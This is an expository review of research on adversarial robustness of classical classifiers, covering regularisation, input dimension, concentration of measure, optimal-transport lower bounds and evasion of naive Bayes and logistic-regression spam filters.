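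The calculation doesn't involve the number of features, and two are enough for a severe tilt. The data only need a direction of low variance, which images usually have. The calculation shows that a fragile classifier of nearly the same accuracy exists, but doesn't explain why a learner would choose it.

### Regularisation controls the angle

Tanay and Griffin thought boundaries tilt when the learner fits a few awkward training examples too closely. To test this, they went back to the black-and-white task and replaced 5% of the images with noise. No classifier can do better than chance on those images, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%.

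Most SVMs in practice do not insist on separating every training example. They minimise a total penalty called the hinge loss, plus a penalty on large weights. With y for an example's label, +1 or −1, and f(x) for its score, its hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y × f(x)).

The hinge loss is zero if the score is at least 1 on the correct side, and it rises steadily as the score moves towards the wrong side. A regularised SVM trained with this loss misclassified 2.2% of the corrupted training set, and its boundary deviated by only about 3 degrees. A basic SVM without regularisation separated every training image, including the noise, and its boundary deviated by about 87 degrees.

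That tilt reduces the average distance from about 34 to about 1.6, by the formula above. A perturbation of length 1.6 spread over 10,000 pixels changes each by about 0.016, or four steps in an 8-bit file. Tanay and Griffin reported that these perturbations were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool GoogLeNet. The basic SVM still has the widest margin of any hyperplane that separates those images, but the margin is narrow because the hyperplane has to separate noise images whose labels are arbitrary.

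The same pattern appeared with 3s and 7s across seven strengths of regularisation. As regularisation weakened, the deviation angle rose from about 4 degrees to about 83, which cuts the average distance to an eighth. At the three weakest settings, the training error approached zero while the test error rose. The SVM had shifted its weight towards directions in which the digits vary little. It never used directions in which they do not vary at all, which is expected because its weights are a sum of training examples.

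On this problem, the most accurate SVM on new digits was the middle one of the seven, not one of the most fragile. Tanay and Griffin describe the angle as rising almost linearly across the settings, which would put the middle SVM's angle near 44 degrees and its average distance at about 72% of the greatest possible.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* traces the effect to the hinge loss. Strong regularisation keeps the weights so small that every example has a score between −1 and 1. Every example then contributes to the loss in proportion to its distance from the boundary, and the loss is lowest when the average distance is as large as possible. With weak regularisation the weights grow, most examples reach a loss of zero, and the few that the SVM still misclassifies determine the boundary's position. For this article, Tanay and Griffin trained 81 SVMs on each pair of digits. Whether the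 boundary tilted severely depended on how hard the pair was to separate, and they contrast 7s and 9s with 0s and 1s.

However, regularisation fails if the learner has first rescaled the pixels. Tanay and Griffin tried two routine kinds of preprocessing. Normalisation gives every pixel the same variance, and whitening does so for every direction in the data. Each time, they chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, and the SVMs misclassified only 1.2% and 1.5% of the test digits respectively. Yet the boundaries deviated by about 86 degrees after normalisation and almost 90 degrees after whitening. A perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ changed the whitened SVM's classification.

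Rescaling magnifies the pixels that hardly vary. The SVM can then rely on them with modest weights, which the penalty does not discourage, and an attacker can fool it with tiny changes to the original pixels. Two SVMs with the same penalty and similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in robustness, depending on how their data was scaled. Setting a minimum variance before rescaling would prevent the most extreme magnification.

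### What a regularised SVM already guards against

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor gave regularisation a more exact meaning in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008). They proved that penalising the norm of an SVM's weights also trains it against an imaginary worst-case attack on the training examples, which stand in for inputs the SVM will classify later.

Suppose the attacker can move the training examples by a total distance of at most c. The learner wants the linear classifier with the smallest total hinge loss after the worst such attack. Moving an example a distance s lowers its score for the correct class by at most s times the dual norm of the weights, so it raises the hinge loss by at most the same amount. The attacker can therefore add at most c times the dual norm to the total hinge loss.

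The attacker can always add exactly that much if no hyperplane separates the training examples. Every classifier then has at least one example on the wrong side of its boundary or on it. Such an example is already on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so the attacker can spend the whole of c on it and get the full increase. Hence, for every choice of weights,

worst total loss after the attack = total loss before the attack + c × dual norm of w.

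The regularised SVM minimises the right-hand side, so the two problems have the same solutions. The matching penalty is the L2 norm of the weights for an L2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an L-infinity attack. The standard SVM does not penalise that sum.

The condition that no hyperplane separates the examples is a serious restriction for high-dimensional data. If there are no more examples than dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any set of examples, whatever their labels. If one separates them with a margin wider than c, scaling up the classifier's weights can reduce the worst loss after the attack to zero, and the equation fails for that classifier. The right-hand side is still an upper limit on the worst loss, but the exact equivalence is lost when training data are sparse.

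The attacker's budget, c, is also shared among all the examples. With 1,000 examples and c equal to 10, the attacker can move one example by 10 or all of them by 0.01 each. But an attacker on a deployed classifier can usually move every input by the full limit. To cover moves of 0.5 for every example, c must be 500, and the argument then gives only an upper limit on the loss.

Most software penalises the squared norm, λ‖w‖², instead of the norm. The solution also solves the norm-penalised problem with c = 2λ‖w‖, because the two penalties have the same slope at that point. The budget such an SVM guards against therefore depends on the learned weights, and a user who sets λ doesn't know the budget before training.

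Goodfellow and colleagues made a related calculation for logistic regression under an L-infinity attack. The drop in score caused by the attack is part of the loss, so its effect can fade once the classifier is confident about an example. An ordinary weight penalty still applies however large the examples' margins are. It therefore restricts the weights more than necessary, which can impair training.

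### Filtering an image before the SVM sees it

A linear SVM can also gain robustness from a preprocessing step. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that a few simple patterns are enough to describe most images. "Sparsity" refers to this small number of patterns, not to the number of training examples.

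Their filter rewrites the image as a weighted sum of N small wave-like patterns, called wavelets, then rebuilds it from only the K wavelets with the largest coefficients. An L-infinity perturbation spreads over all the wavelets, so the filter removes most of it. They modelled the SVM's weights as random and proved that, if the attacker ignores the filter, it reduces the attack's effect on the score to about K/N of its original size. Against an attacker who knows about the filter, the reduction is weaker by a factor that grows only like a power of log N.

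The test of the defence used images of the digits 3 and 7 and kept 2% of the coefficients. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and the attacker could change each by 0.25, which is 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| | SVM alone | SVM with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.20% correct | 98.59% correct |
| Attacker ignores the filter | 0% | 97.31% |
| Attacker takes the filter into account | 0% | 94.62% |

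The filter did not reduce clean accuracy in this test. But the proof assumes that the attack is too weak to change which K patterns the filter keeps, and the attack in the last row relies on the same assumption. When Marzi and colleagues let the filter keep many more patterns, that attack did less damage than the one that ignored the filter, which suggests that it was no longer the best attack available. They noted that an attack with repeated, adaptive steps would do better in that case, but they did not try one. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 94.62%, and a better attack might show that it is lower.

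The defence also depends on the norm. An L2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into the patterns that the filter keeps. With random weights, the effect on the score then falls only to about √(K/N) of its original size. When K/N is 2%, that is about a seventh, compared with a fiftieth for the L-infinity attacker who ignores the filter.

### Infinitely many features and a limited change in the score

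Extra features don't always make a classifier easier to attack. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel has a feature space with infinitely many dimensions, but an attacker can't change those features one by one. They are all computed from the input, and a small change to the input moves them only a limited distance in total.

Under the Gaussian kernel, every input's list of derived features has length 1, which is why inputs an L2 distance r apart are only √(2 − 2 exp(−γr²)) apart in feature space. A larger γ means a narrower kernel. The score is a dot product with the weights plus a constant, so

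change in score ≤ ‖w‖ × √(2 − 2 exp(−γr²)).

With a weight norm of 10 and a γ of 0.01, a change of length 1 can move the score by at most 1.41, so an input with a score of 2 is certain to keep its label. The next table gives the L2 distance within which an input with a score of 2 is safe.

| Weight norm ‖w‖ | γ = 0.01 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels or derived features, but the number of pixels matters if the attacker has an L-infinity limit. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L2 length of 2.8 in an image of 784 pixels and 39 in a color image with 150,528 values. At that length the bound reaches its maximum of 1.41 × ‖w‖ and gives almost no protection. A developer can compensate by choosing a wider kernel for larger images. If γ is 1/d, changing every pixel by 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.14 × ‖w‖,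 whatever the size of the image.

The guarantee then depends on the weight norm, which the data and the training determine. If the kernel is so narrow that no two training examples count as similar, the SVM must fit each one separately. With 10,000 examples, each contributing a weight of about 1, the norm is about √10,000, or 100. A wider kernel and stronger regularisation can give a much smaller norm, if the classes allow it.

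This argument is consistent with the theorems about geometry. When those theorems show that nearly every input is close to an error, the kernel bound implies that typical inputs have small scores relative to the weight norm. The bound gives only a minimum safe distance, so the robustness of a trained kernel SVM still has to be measured.

### Classifiers that respond only near their training examples

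A linear score keeps growing as an input moves further from the boundary, even in regions with no training data. Radial-basis-function (RBF) networks compute their scores from the distance between the input and stored centres, so their confidence is high only near those centres. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign attack gave a shallow RBF network an error rate of 55.4%, compared with 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier.

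The RBF network also had low confidence in its wrong answers, whereas the softmax classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 79.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" because of this low confidence, which would help a system that can refuse to answer or pass a doubtful case to a person. But the network was still wrong on more than half of the attacked inputs, so it is vulnerable by the usual measure of robust accuracy.

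Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, gave a guarantee for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the label of the closest training example. They assumed that each class lies on its own low-dimensional surface in the input space, that any two points of different classes are at least 2R apart, and that every point has a training example of its own class within a distance δ. An attacker may move an input by up to ε, which is less than R.

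After the attack, the input is at most ε + δ from a training example of its own class and at least 2R − ε from every example of another class. The nearest neighbour therefore has the right label if

δ < 2(R − ε).

For example, if the classes are 2 apart and the attacker can move an input by 0.5, training examples within a distance of just under 1 are enough. The rule holds for any norm and does not depend on the number of features.

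The difficulty is that the number of examples needed to cover the surface on which the data lie grows exponentially with the surface's dimension, though not with the number of pixels. A regular grid needs about 200 examples to have one within a distance of 1 of every point on a flat square with sides of 20, and about 10¹⁵ for the ten-dimensional equivalent.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the idea on two parallel planes in a space with many more dimensions. With 450 training examples, a nearest-neighbour classifier withstood every attack they tried, while a network trained on attacked inputs did worse even with 6,498. The layout may have favoured the nearest-neighbour classifier. If the examples form the same grid on both planes, each one has a counterpart directly opposite, and the classifier's boundary lies exactly halfway between the planes however coarse the grid is.

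Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's results on handwritten digits also need careful interpretation. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5, a nearest-neighbour classifier stayed 78% accurate, while an adversarially trained network fell to 0%. But the attack was designed for the network. An attacker with that limit can turn every pixel of every digit the same grey, so no classifier can stay 78% accurate against every attack within the limit. When they designed an attack for the nearest-neighbour classifier, moving images away from neighbours of their own class and towards others, it succeeded. Some of those images had begun to look like the other digit, so part of that success may reflect a real change of class.

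The guarantee also assumes that each point has one certain label. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri studied uncertain labels in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017). As Khoury and Hadfield-Menell summarise it, a vote among a small, fixed number of neighbours is not robust in this case, but a vote among at least on the order of √(d × n × log n) neighbours is. When the examples around an input have mixed labels, some of them have the wrong label, and an attacker can exploit these if only a few neighbours vote.

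For the 60,000 training digits with 784 pixels each, that expression is about 22,700, more than a third of the training set. A vote that large would blur most of the distinctions among the ten digits. The result gives only an order of magnitude, so the number needed in practice could be smaller. But when data is so sparse that n/d is below log n, the expression exceeds n, so there are too few examples for the vote and the guarantee does not apply.

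### What the robustness costs

Those who see the weakness as general can reply that many of these remedies make a classifier less useful. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that RBF units generalise poorly because they do not tolerate any substantial transformation of the input. A digit moved a few pixels to the side can be far from every stored centre. The group also tried deeper RBF networks and other designs with quadratic units, but every one nonlinear enough to resist attack made many errors even on its training data.

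Regularisation can also reduce accuracy. In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, the regularisation strength that gives the greatest average distance does not give the lowest error. At the highest settings, the article reports very high training and test errors for some pairs of digits, such as 1s and 8s. Part of the reason is that the average distance doesn't depend on the constant b, so little in the SVM's training objective still keeps the boundary midway between the classes. When Goodfellow and colleagues penalised the weights in the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left it with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but gave no regularisation benefit.

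Even perfect regularisation can't raise the average distance from the data to a linear classifier's boundary above half the distance between the class averages. The class averages are close together for Fawzi and colleagues' photographs of airplanes and automobiles, so those photographs will lie close to a linear SVM's boundary on average. To increase that distance, the developer needs a nonlinear classifier or different features, and new features bring back the problem that Tanay and Griffin found with rescaled pixels.

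## Whether more dimensions by themselves make classifiers weaker

An attacker who may change every feature by a fixed amount can shift a linear classifier's score in proportion to d, the number of features. Tanay and Griffin objected that this shift matters only relative to the score of the unchanged input. If that score also grows in proportion to d, the attacker needs the same change per feature whatever d is, so adding features does not make the classifier weaker.

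### When the score keeps pace with the attack

Whether adding dimensions makes a linear classifier easier to attack depends on how far its features agree with one another. Suppose there are d features, every weight has size m, and each feature contributes an amount of size m × s to the score. If every contribution points towards the correct class, the score is s × m × d. An attack of size ε per feature shifts the score by ε × m × d, so the attacker needs ε to equal s, however many features there are. If the contributions are equally likely to point either way, they mostly cancel. The score is then typically only s × m × √d, and a change of s/√d per feature is enough.

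The earlier example had an image with 900 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and a score of 4.5. Suppose the number of pixels rises to 90,000 while the weights stay the same size.

| | Score | Change per pixel that flips the label |
|---|---|---|
| 900 pixels | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| 90,000 pixels, contributions agree as before | 450 | 0.05 |
| 90,000 pixels, contributions mostly cancel | 45 | 0.005 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 in a pixel's value is little more than one step in an 8-bit image. A classifier with random weights is an example of the cancelling case. Trained classifiers do better, and their accuracy is a rough indication of how much better.

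Suppose each feature carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The noise in the score then has a standard deviation of σ × m × √d. A classifier that is right 97.7% of the time has an average score two standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, so a change of 2σ/√d per feature brings a typical input to the boundary. With σ equal to 0.2, the change per feature is 0.013 for 900 features and 0.0013 for 90,000. If accuracy stays the same as independent features are added, the classifier must therefore become easier to attack. The distance per feature holds steady only if accuracy rises, because the signal is then growing faster than the noise.

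That calculation fails when features share noise, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph do. Shared noise does not cancel, so it can grow in proportion to d, as the signal does. Accuracy and the distance per pixel can then both stay the same as d grows.

### The same digits with more pixels

Tanay and Griffin tested their objection with their linear SVM for handwritten 3s and 7s. They used the original images of 28 by 28 pixels and a version enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation, which fills in new pixels from the values of their neighbours. They added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to both versions. The SVM misclassified 2.7% of digits at either size. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, both lengths come to a typical change of 0.16 per pixel, so multiplying the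 number of pixels by 51 made almost no difference to how much each pixel had to change.

A linear SVM was almost bound to behave this way. If enlarging an image copies each pixel into a b by b block, all the copies in a block receive the same weight, because an SVM's weights are a weighted sum of its training examples. With regularisation adjusted to match, the SVM for large images is the SVM for small images with each weight divided equally among the copies, and every L2 distance is exactly b times as long. Interpolation is slightly smoother than copying, but the enlarged digits still vary in at most 784 independent directions out of 40,000.

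The test therefore refutes the claim that the number of pixels alone decides how vulnerable a classifier is. It can't show what happens when new features bring new information or their own noise. The noise that Tanay and Griffin added varies only slightly in the other 39,216 directions and is unrelated to the digit. An SVM with little regularisation could still tilt its boundary into those directions. Tanay and Griffin used enough regularisation to reduce accuracy somewhat, as they acknowledged, so the comparison doesn't show whether enlarging the images would have weakened a lightly regularised SVM more.

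In *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2019) trained logistic regression on images of 3s and 7s at 10 by 10, 18 by 18, 28 by 28 and 36 by 36 pixels, with different strengths of regularisation. They divided the average distance to the boundary by √d to make the sizes comparable. For a given strength of regularisation, the scaled distance and the accuracy were almost the same at all four sizes.

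Megyeri and colleagues nevertheless argue that robustness is inherently very low in very high dimensions, because a hyperplane with random weights passes very close to any input. They conclude that a robust hyperplane is very special, and suspect that training, which usually starts from a random hyperplane, has trouble finding it.

Their second dataset supports a milder version of this. It has two normally distributed classes whose centres differ by 1 in every feature, with a standard deviation of 2. Each feature helps distinguish the classes, so they become easier to separate as d grows. Training found the best hyperplane in almost every case, but this was difficult with weak regularisation and many features. The classifier soon got nearly everything right, so its loss was close to zero and did little to move the hyperplane towards a better position. With no regularisation, even an extremely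 strict stopping rule ended training too soon.

On both datasets, distance took much longer to level off than accuracy. A developer who stops training when accuracy levels off may therefore get a more fragile classifier than the same method could have produced with longer training. Extra features can make this problem worse, but they don't rule out a robust hyperplane, and the digit experiment shows no general decline in robustness as size increases.

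### Why enlarged images weaken neural networks

Enlarging images makes neural networks easier to attack under ordinary training. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, began by correcting Goodfellow's calculation, which assumes that the average weight stays the same size as features are added. Engineers normally give a unit smaller initial weights when it has more inputs, to keep its output about the same size. With d inputs, the typical weight is then proportional to 1/√d, and the attacker's effect grows like √d instead of d.

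For example, if the inputs to one such unit have a typical size of 1, its output does too. An attacker who may change each input by 0.01 can shift the output by about 0.24 if there are 900 inputs, and by about 3.1 if there are 150,528. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, before training, the vulnerability of many networks of rectified linear units grows like √d, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The result also covers L2 attacks if the permitted length of the perturbation grows with the image so that the change per pixel stays the same.

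To test whether the effect of dimension survives training, researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the networks became easier to attack as the images grew. The slope of the loss, summed over all input features, rose in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input features.

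Copying pixels should have left the linear SVM unchanged, but it harmed the networks, probably again because they start from random weights. Suppose four copies of a pixel have weights of 0.6, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.1. In an unaltered image the copies are identical, so only the sum of the weights, 0.4, affects the score. An attacker can raise the copies with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, so the change in the score depends on the sum of the absolute weights, 1.4. Four weights of 0.1 would give each clean image the same score as before, but the sum available to the attacker would be only 0.4. Gradient descent on clean images adjusts all four weights by the same amount, so it never removes the differences between them.

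As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strengthened adversarial training, in which networks train on attacked images, vulnerability depended less and less on image size until the dependence disappeared. Accuracy began to fall at about the time the dependence had nearly gone. By then, the balance between accuracy and vulnerability was much the same at all four image sizes, as if the networks first shrank each image back to 32 pixels a side.

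Shafahi and colleagues found the same pattern in digits enlarged to 56 by 56 and 112 by 112 pixels. Ordinary networks were much easier to fool on the larger images. After adversarial training, each doubling of the image's width doubled the L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool a network, so the change per pixel stayed the same.

They also proved that the best achievable robustness must scale in exactly this way. Anyone with a classifier for small images can build one for large images by averaging each block of b by b pixels and classifying the result. Averaging shrinks the L2 length of any perturbation by a factor of at least b, so the new classifier withstands perturbations b times as long. In the other direction, an attacker can copy a perturbation of a small image onto the large one, which makes it exactly b times as long. The extra weakness of ordinary networks on enlarged digits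 therefore comes from how they are trained.

Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that copied pixels do not add. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues collected about 80,000 photographs in 12 classes, at 256 pixels a side, and compared them with scaled-down versions. Under ordinary training, networks were again more vulnerable at higher resolution. Under adversarial training, the original photographs allowed a much better balance between accuracy and vulnerability than the reduced ones did. More dimensions made robustness easier to achieve in this experiment, because the photographs contained extra useful detail and adversarial training taught the networks to use it in ways that resisted attack.

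The amount of training data may also matter. During training, the slope of the loss fell on the training images but rose on new ones, and the gap between them widened with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that, away from its training examples, a network may revert towards the properties of its random starting weights. If so, larger inputs make networks more vulnerable partly because they leave more for the training data to correct.

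### Digits and photographs with equally many features

A comparison of two datasets with nearly the same number of features suggests that dimension is not the main cause of vulnerability. Shafahi and colleagues compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 features, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. Classifiers were far easier to attack on the photographs, with or without adversarial training.

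Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to complexity. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, so the digits occupy a tiny region of the space of possible images, and their theorem guarantees little for such compact classes. The CIFAR-10 photographs are more spread out, which brings them closer to the theorem's conditions. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate complexity, because CIFAR-10 is also a harder task on which classifiers make more mistakes even without an attack. The experiment does show that the number of features poorly predicts vulnerability across datasets.

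### Many weak features

So far the extra features have mostly been copies. To work out what happens when each new feature adds a little evidence of its own, we can use a calculation by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. They proved that a linear classifier is the best possible one for two normally distributed classes with opposite means, even under attack.

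Let feature i have a mean of μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. An L-infinity attacker with a limit of ε can cancel any feature whose mean is no larger than ε, and can reduce the mean of every other feature by ε. For positive means, the lowest possible error rate under attack is

Φ(−√(sum of (μᵢ − ε)² over the features with μᵢ > ε)),

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Weak features drop out of the formula altogether.

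Suppose there are nine strong features with a mean of 1 and 10,000 weak ones with a mean of 0.05. The attacker may change each feature by 0.1. The most accurate classifier on clean inputs uses all the features and weights each by its mean.

| Classifier | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,009 features, weighted by their means | About 3 in a billion | 99.8% |
| The nine strong features only | 0.13% | 0.35% |

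The weak features agree with one another, so their part of the score grows in proportion to their number, as Tanay and Griffin said. But the attacker's effect through those features grows twice as fast, because 0.1 is twice 0.05. The classifier is robust without the weak features, but the attack flips a typical input once there are more than 3,240 of them. Both sides of the dispute can be right about such data. Adding features never makes the best robust classifier worse, since it doesn't have to use them, but it can destroy the robustness of a classifier trained only for clean accuracy.

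Whether this attack causes a true error depends on what defines the class, as with the brightness of the line images. Each weak feature is real evidence, and the attacker has reversed it, but a judge who goes by the nine strong features would say the class hasn't changed.

### How concentrated real images are

Theorems about concentration of measure show that, in some kinds of high-dimensional data, if a classifier makes some errors, nearly every input is close to one of them. To test whether photographs are data of this kind, a researcher can look for a set that contains, say, 5% of the images and that an attacker could reach from as few of the others as possible. A classifier that made errors only in that set would resist attack on every image from which the attacker couldn't reach it. Any such set therefore gives an upper limit on the harm that concentration alone can force, and a better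 search can only lower that limit.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, carried out this search under an L-infinity limit. They drew boxes around dense clusters of images and used everything outside the boxes as the error set. For CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, they found an error set that contained 5.9% of the test images, and 18.1% of the images were either in the set or within 8/255 of it. An adversarially trained network from 2018 had an error rate of 53.0% under attacks of the same size. Because that network misclassified 12.7% of clean images, they searched again for an error set of about that size. This time 29.2% of the images were in the set or within 8/255 of it, still far below the network's error rate under attack.

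On handwritten digits, the network seemed close to the limit. It misclassified 10.7% of digits when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.3, compared with 8.3% for the best set the search had found.

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found much better sets by searching only half-spaces, the regions on one side of a hyperplane. The distance formula for linear classifiers gives each image's exact distance from a half-space. The next table compares the two searches on held-out images. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

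| Data | Limit per pixel | Intended size of error set | Reach, boxes | Reach, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The digits network had looked close to the limit only because the first search had missed the best sets. Prescott and colleagues also tried both searches on artificial data with 784 independent, normally distributed features, for which theory gives the exact answer. When the attacker could change each feature by one standard deviation, the smallest possible reach of a set holding 5% of the data was 26.0%. The half-space search found 26.4%, and the search with boxes found 89.8%.

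Theory also explains why images with thousands of pixels can be so little concentrated. For normally distributed data under an L2 limit, Prescott and colleagues showed that the smallest possible reach of a set holding a share α of the data is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/s),

where s is the standard deviation of the data in the direction in which they vary most. The number of dimensions does not appear. It matters only indirectly, through how large s is compared with the typical length of an input.

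Suppose inputs have 900 features and typically lie about 30 from their average. If they vary equally in all directions, s is 1, and a perturbation of length 1.6, about 5% of that typical distance, brings half the data within reach of an error set that contains 5% of the data. If a quarter of the total variance lies in one direction, s is 15, and the perturbation must have length 25 to bring half the data within reach. Photographs are more like the second case, because properties such as overall brightness change thousands of pixels together.

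Under an L-infinity limit, the number of dimensions can have no effect on vulnerability, even when the features are independent and equally variable. The best error set then depends on a single feature, so changing the others does not help the attacker. This is why only 26.0% of the artificial data were within reach of the error set, although the attacker could move all 784 features by a full standard deviation.

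Mahloujifar and colleagues obtained similar results under L2 limits. Expanding a set that held 5.1% of CIFAR-10 images by a distance of 0.49 raised its share to only 5.8%. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

The evidence for that is good, but both groups showed only that a harmless arrangement of errors exists, not that any learner can find a classifier with those errors. Building one from the set would require knowing the true class of every image outside it. Prescott and colleagues say that such a classifier may or may not be learnable. The comparison also uses a network from 2018, and a more robust network would narrow the gap.

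### How close the classes lie

An error set with a small reach doesn't help much if the classes are too close together. An attacker might then turn a 3 and a 7 into the same image, and no classifier could label both correctly. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated how often this must happen.

Suppose an attacker may move an image by an L2 distance of up to ε. If a 3 and a 7 are no more than 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and the classifier gets at least one of the two wrong. Now pair off as many 3s and 7s as possible in this way, using each image only once. With k images in each class and p such pairs, every classifier has an error rate under attack of at least

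p ÷ (2k).

For instance, with 2,000 images in each class and 200 pairs, the minimum is 5%. Bhagoji and colleagues used optimal transport, the theory of how best to match two distributions, to prove that some classifier reaches this minimum. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) develops the same approach, and *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends it to more than two classes.

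Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under L-infinity limits, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were of little interest. Under L2 limits, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the minimum, and the gap grew with the size of the attack and was especially large for CIFAR-10. Training failed altogether for perturbations longer than 1.5 on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST.

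Yet the attacker needed a much longer perturbation to make the two classes indistinguishable in CIFAR-10 than in the other two datasets. Bhagoji and colleagues took this to mean that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. Part of the difference comes from the number of features, since the same change per feature gives about twice the L2 length in a CIFAR-10 image as in a digit. Even so, the networks failed soonest on the dataset whose classes were farthest apart, so the closeness of the classes can't be the main reason the networks failed.

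These minimum error rates are probably too low for the full range of images a classifier would face in use, because they reflect only the distances between the collected images. A sample of only 2,000 images per class may contain no close pair even if the population contains many. The best classifier for a sample can also exploit accidental gaps in it.

### Which versions of the claim survive

The number of raw features doesn't limit how robust a classifier can be. A classifier can average features that repeat one another and ignore features too weak to withstand the attack, so adding features need not make the best robust classifier worse.

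If inputs vary about equally in a great many independent directions, any classifier with a noticeable error rate is open to L2 attacks that are small compared with the inputs. This is a theorem, but the measurements on digits and photographs suggest that it explains little of the vulnerability researchers see in practice.

Dimension also affects robustness through training, because each extra feature adds a weight to learn, and ordinary training does little to correct weights that hardly affect clean accuracy. This explains why networks weaken on enlarged images and recover under adversarial training. It also applies to a linear SVM, though not in the case that Tanay and Griffin tested, because copying pixels doesn't move an SVM's boundary. Adding thousands of features that each carry separate noise or a little new evidence can tilt the boundary, or can increase an attacker's influence on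 the score by more than it increases the score itself, especially when training examples are few.

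## What attacks on support vector machines and other non-neural classifiers found

Spammers were fooling linear classifiers about a decade before Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013. Attacks on linear classifiers and SVMs have usually succeeded, but many worked for reasons that have little to do with the number of features. A successful attack therefore does not by itself show that high dimension caused the vulnerability.

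### Spam filters

A naive Bayes filter, the standard spam filter of the early 2000s, weights each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate email. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold, so it is a linear classifier whose weights come from counting words.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, in which each change to a message has a cost. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message's spam score below the filter's threshold, and gives up if that cost exceeds the value of getting the message through. If all changes cost the same, the spammer can start with those that lower the score most. Unequal costs make the problem harder. Suppose the score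 must fall by 5, and the spammer can lower it by 4 at a cost of 3, by 3 at a cost of 2, or by 2 at a cost of 2. Choosing the largest reduction per unit of cost first leads to the second change and then the first, for a total cost of 5, but the second and third together cost only 4. Dalvi and colleagues proved that finding the best set is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, a well-known hard problem in computing, and gave a practical method that comes as close to the best answer as the user wants. They also trained a filter to account for this spammer's changes, and reported that it could greatly outperform an ordinary one.

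Their spammer knows the filter's weights. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured what spammers could do without knowing them. It trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on about half a million Hotmail messages, using just under 290,000 features, most of them words. Both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate messages, a high figure that partly reflects users' labeling mistakes. The spammer could only add words to a message. The next table shows how many added words it took to get half of the previously blocked spam through, and how many test messages the spammer had to send first.

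| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses good words from public texts | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| Tests words and keeps the first that help | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Tests words and keeps the best | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

These are adversarial examples in the strict sense, because spam with nine extra words is still spam. But they hardly support the argument that many tiny changes add up in a linear score. The spammer changed only nine of 290,000 features, and changed each as much as possible, from absent to present. In the logistic regression filter, one word had enough weight to supply 63% of the score change that the median blocked spam needed to get through. An attacker who can add only a few words looks for those with the largest weights, so the other features hardly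 matter.

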